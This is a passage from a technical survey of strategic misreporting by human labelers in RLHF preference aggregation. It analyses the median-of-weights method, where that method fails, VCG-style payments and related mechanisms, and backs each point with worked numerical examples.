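The key assumption is that the mean features of the available policies form a box (a hyperrectangle), so a policy can raise or lower the average of any feature without affecting the others. If each average can range from −1 to 1, the best policy for known weights sets a feature's average to 1 when its weight is positive and to −1 when it is negative. Only the signs of the weights matter, so taking the median amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature.

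With exact reports, no labeler can gain by lying in such a vote. Suppose you want more of a feature. If the median weight is positive, you already have what you want. If it is negative, reporting a larger positive weight keeps you on the same side of zero, so the median stays negative. Reporting a negative weight can't raise the median either.

The box assumption is essential. Suppose three labelers with weights (3, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0) compare responses a and b from the first example. The median weights are (1, 0.6), under which a is worth 0.8 and b is worth 0.75, so the method picks a. The first labeler prefers b, which is worth 2.25 to them, while a is worth 1.8. If they report (3, 0) instead, the median becomes (1, 0) and the method picks b. The lie works because the only way to get more of the first feature is to accept less of the second.

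The same problem arises in any choice from a fixed list of three or more responses with a separate feature for each, since raising one response's probability lowers another's. This is why the method doesn't contradict the impossibility result. The assumption also seems unrealistic for language models, where thousands of features depend on the same text. A more detailed answer, for example, is usually longer.

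### Approximate honesty and its data requirements

When the learner has to estimate weights from comparisons, lying can pay off a little. A labeler with a weight of 0.05 might exaggerate it so that an estimation error doesn't flip its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain from any lie is at most a constant times

κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and δ is now the failure probability. The factor κ_i is the coverage norm of whichever policy labeler i's data cover worst. Guarantees on welfare usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead the learner to almost any policy. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, with ten features and κ_i = 2, the bound is 0.06 for 10,000 comparisons per labeler. For the 19 comparisons of a typical PRISM participant,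 it is 1.5.

For honest labelers, the average welfare loss has the rough bound given earlier,

√(d/k) + C · k · √(d/n),

where C is the highest coverage norm of π* in any labeler's data. The first term is for using the median instead of the mean, and the second is for estimation error. With ten features, 100 labelers, 10,000 comparisons each and C = 2, the terms are 0.32 and 6.3. Bringing the second term down to 0.32 would take four million comparisons from each labeler.

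The factor k in the second term comes from a proof that replaces the labelers' true weights with estimates one at a time and adds up the changes in the median. This factor is probably too pessimistic. If the estimate of a given weight is off by at most 0.1 for every labeler, the median is also off by at most 0.1, however many labelers there are. A bound based on this fact wouldn't need the factor k, but it would require accurate estimates of every weight, not just good coverage of π*.

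### When the median misses the mean

The first term, √(d/k), has a more serious problem. It relies on a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as k grows. The preprint assumes only that the weights are independent draws from a thin-tailed ("sub-Gaussian") distribution, which isn't enough to guarantee the lemma.

Suppose there is one feature, which policies can set anywhere from −1 to 1. If 60% of people give it a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean weight is 0.34 and the median is −0.1.

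| | Feature set to | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 1 | 0.34 |
| Policy based on the median | −1 | −0.34 |

The suboptimality is 0.68 and the approximation ratio is −1. More comparisons don't help, and more labelers make the mistake more likely. The median is negative about 75% of the time with 11 randomly drawn labelers and 98% with 101. The lemma's proof fails because thin tails limit how often weights fall far from the mean but don't ensure that half of them fall on each side of it.

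This familiar failure of majority voting undermines the claim by Kleine Buening and colleagues that their method converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labelers and samples increase.

The claim holds if each weight's distribution is symmetric around its mean and has enough people near the center. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the median of k labelers typically differs from the mean by about 1.25σ/√k. Symmetry alone isn't enough. If half the population has a weight of −1 and half has 1.2, the mean is 0.1, but the median of an odd number of labelers is either −1 or 1.2, depending on which group supplies more of them. Aouad and colleagues rely on a similar symmetry assumption for their sign estimator.

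Since only signs matter under the box assumption, the policy is also right whenever the median and mean weights have the same sign on every feature. If 60% of people have a weight of 0.1 on a feature and 40% have a weight of 1, the median is far below the mean, but no welfare is lost. When the signs differ on a feature, the loss from that feature is twice the size of its mean weight. This loss is at most two standard deviations of the weight, because the median and mean of any distribution are at most one standard deviation apart.

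Exaggeration can increase the welfare loss, although the preprint argues that it never does when labelers keep the sign of every weight. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of 0.1 on a feature and 40% have a weight of −1, so the mean is −0.34. With few comparisons, the sign of the median is uncertain, so a pessimistic policy sets the feature to 0 and loses 0.34. If the majority exaggerates its weight to 1, the median becomes clearly positive, the policy sets the feature to 1, and the loss doubles to 0.68.

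### Charging labelers for their influence

Payments can avoid the impossibility results, which cover only methods that don't use money. Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. The learner picks the response with the highest total reported reward and charges each labeler for the harm their presence causes the others. The charge is the highest total reward the others could have had without this labeler, minus their total reward from the chosen response, both calculated from the others' reports.

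In the first example, labeler 2 would get 1/2 from a if labeler 1 weren't there. The table shows why labeler 1 no longer gains by lying.

| Labeler 1 reports | Choice | True utility | Charge | Utility minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | b | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The mechanism works because a labeler's utility minus the charge equals their own reward plus everyone else's reported reward, minus an amount they can't affect. The learner maximizes the sum of the reported rewards, so an honest report makes it maximize what the labeler wants. Honest labelers still sometimes pay. Labeler 1 could have had 3/4 without labeler 2 but gets only 1/2 from a, so labeler 2 owes 1/4 despite reporting honestly. In a large group, few people change the outcome, so most pay nothing.

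Park and colleagues use a version in which labelers report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. They first show how a labeler can manipulate the result when there are no charges. One rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives to each answer and rescales these to add up to 1. Suppose one labeler's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else reports (0.2, 0.8). If that labeler reports honestly, the result is (1/3, 2/3). Reporting (13/15, 2/15) instead moves the result to exactly (0.6, 0.4), however many other labelers there are.

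With suitable charges, each labeler does best by reporting honestly, and the method maximizes welfare. But "welfare" here means how close the combined opinion is to each person's own, not the expected reward J_i. Two people with the same opinion count equally even if a bad answer would seriously harm one and only annoy the other.

Charges also require converting rewards into money. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that models with payments essentially measure everyone's utility in dollars, which makes it natural to add utilities up. But a rich labeler may be willing to pay more than a poor one for the same improvement, so the policy would favor the rich. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as taxes, or that AI companies could adjust what they pay each labeler. A company could deduct charges from a fixed fee, but the fee would have to cover the highest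 possible charge.

### Other models of strategic labelers

Another approach is to restrict what labelers can lie about. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies the limit in which choices contain no randomness, so labelers can misreport which response they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. RLHF then converges to a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, much like the median method under the box assumption. At finite temperature, where choices are partly random, labelers can also manipulate how often they pick each response, as labeler 1 did by picking b 68% of the time instead of 56%. RLHF stays close to the strategyproof rule when labelers are decisive on every query that matters in deployment.

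This result creates something close to a dilemma for average welfare, because the frequencies that labelers can manipulate are also the learner's main evidence of how strongly people care. Removing them makes lying harder but again lets a majority with mild preferences outvote a minority with more at stake.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are less manipulable than Borda-like averaging, such as rules that elect the option that beats every other by majority whenever one exists. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to these rules when they are deterministic, so they can at best make successful lies rarer or harder to find. The paper also suggests explicitly modeling differences between labelers and asking them for richer feedback.

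*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) makes a different assumption about what labelers want. In its setting, a platform repeatedly collects feedback from workers and weights them. The paper calls a method truthful if honest workers end up with more long-term influence or pay than they would by lying, and efficient if the average regret per round approaches zero. This definition of truthfulness suits workers who want influence or income for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out a lie by someone who would give up later influence to get one particular answer.

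Many paid labelers may not care about the policy and may just want to finish quickly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore model effort as well as truthfulness. The median method gives such labelers no reason to work harder, because it relies on labelers caring about the resulting policy.

Payments could reward effort, but the developer can't check a matter of taste against a correct answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods for eliciting honest opinions, including the Bayesian truth serum and output agreement. The simplest form of output agreement pays two people when their answers match, which works poorly when labelers have different tastes. If 70% of labelers prefer one response, a labeler in the minority would match a random partner 30% of the time by being honest and 70% of the time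 by lying.
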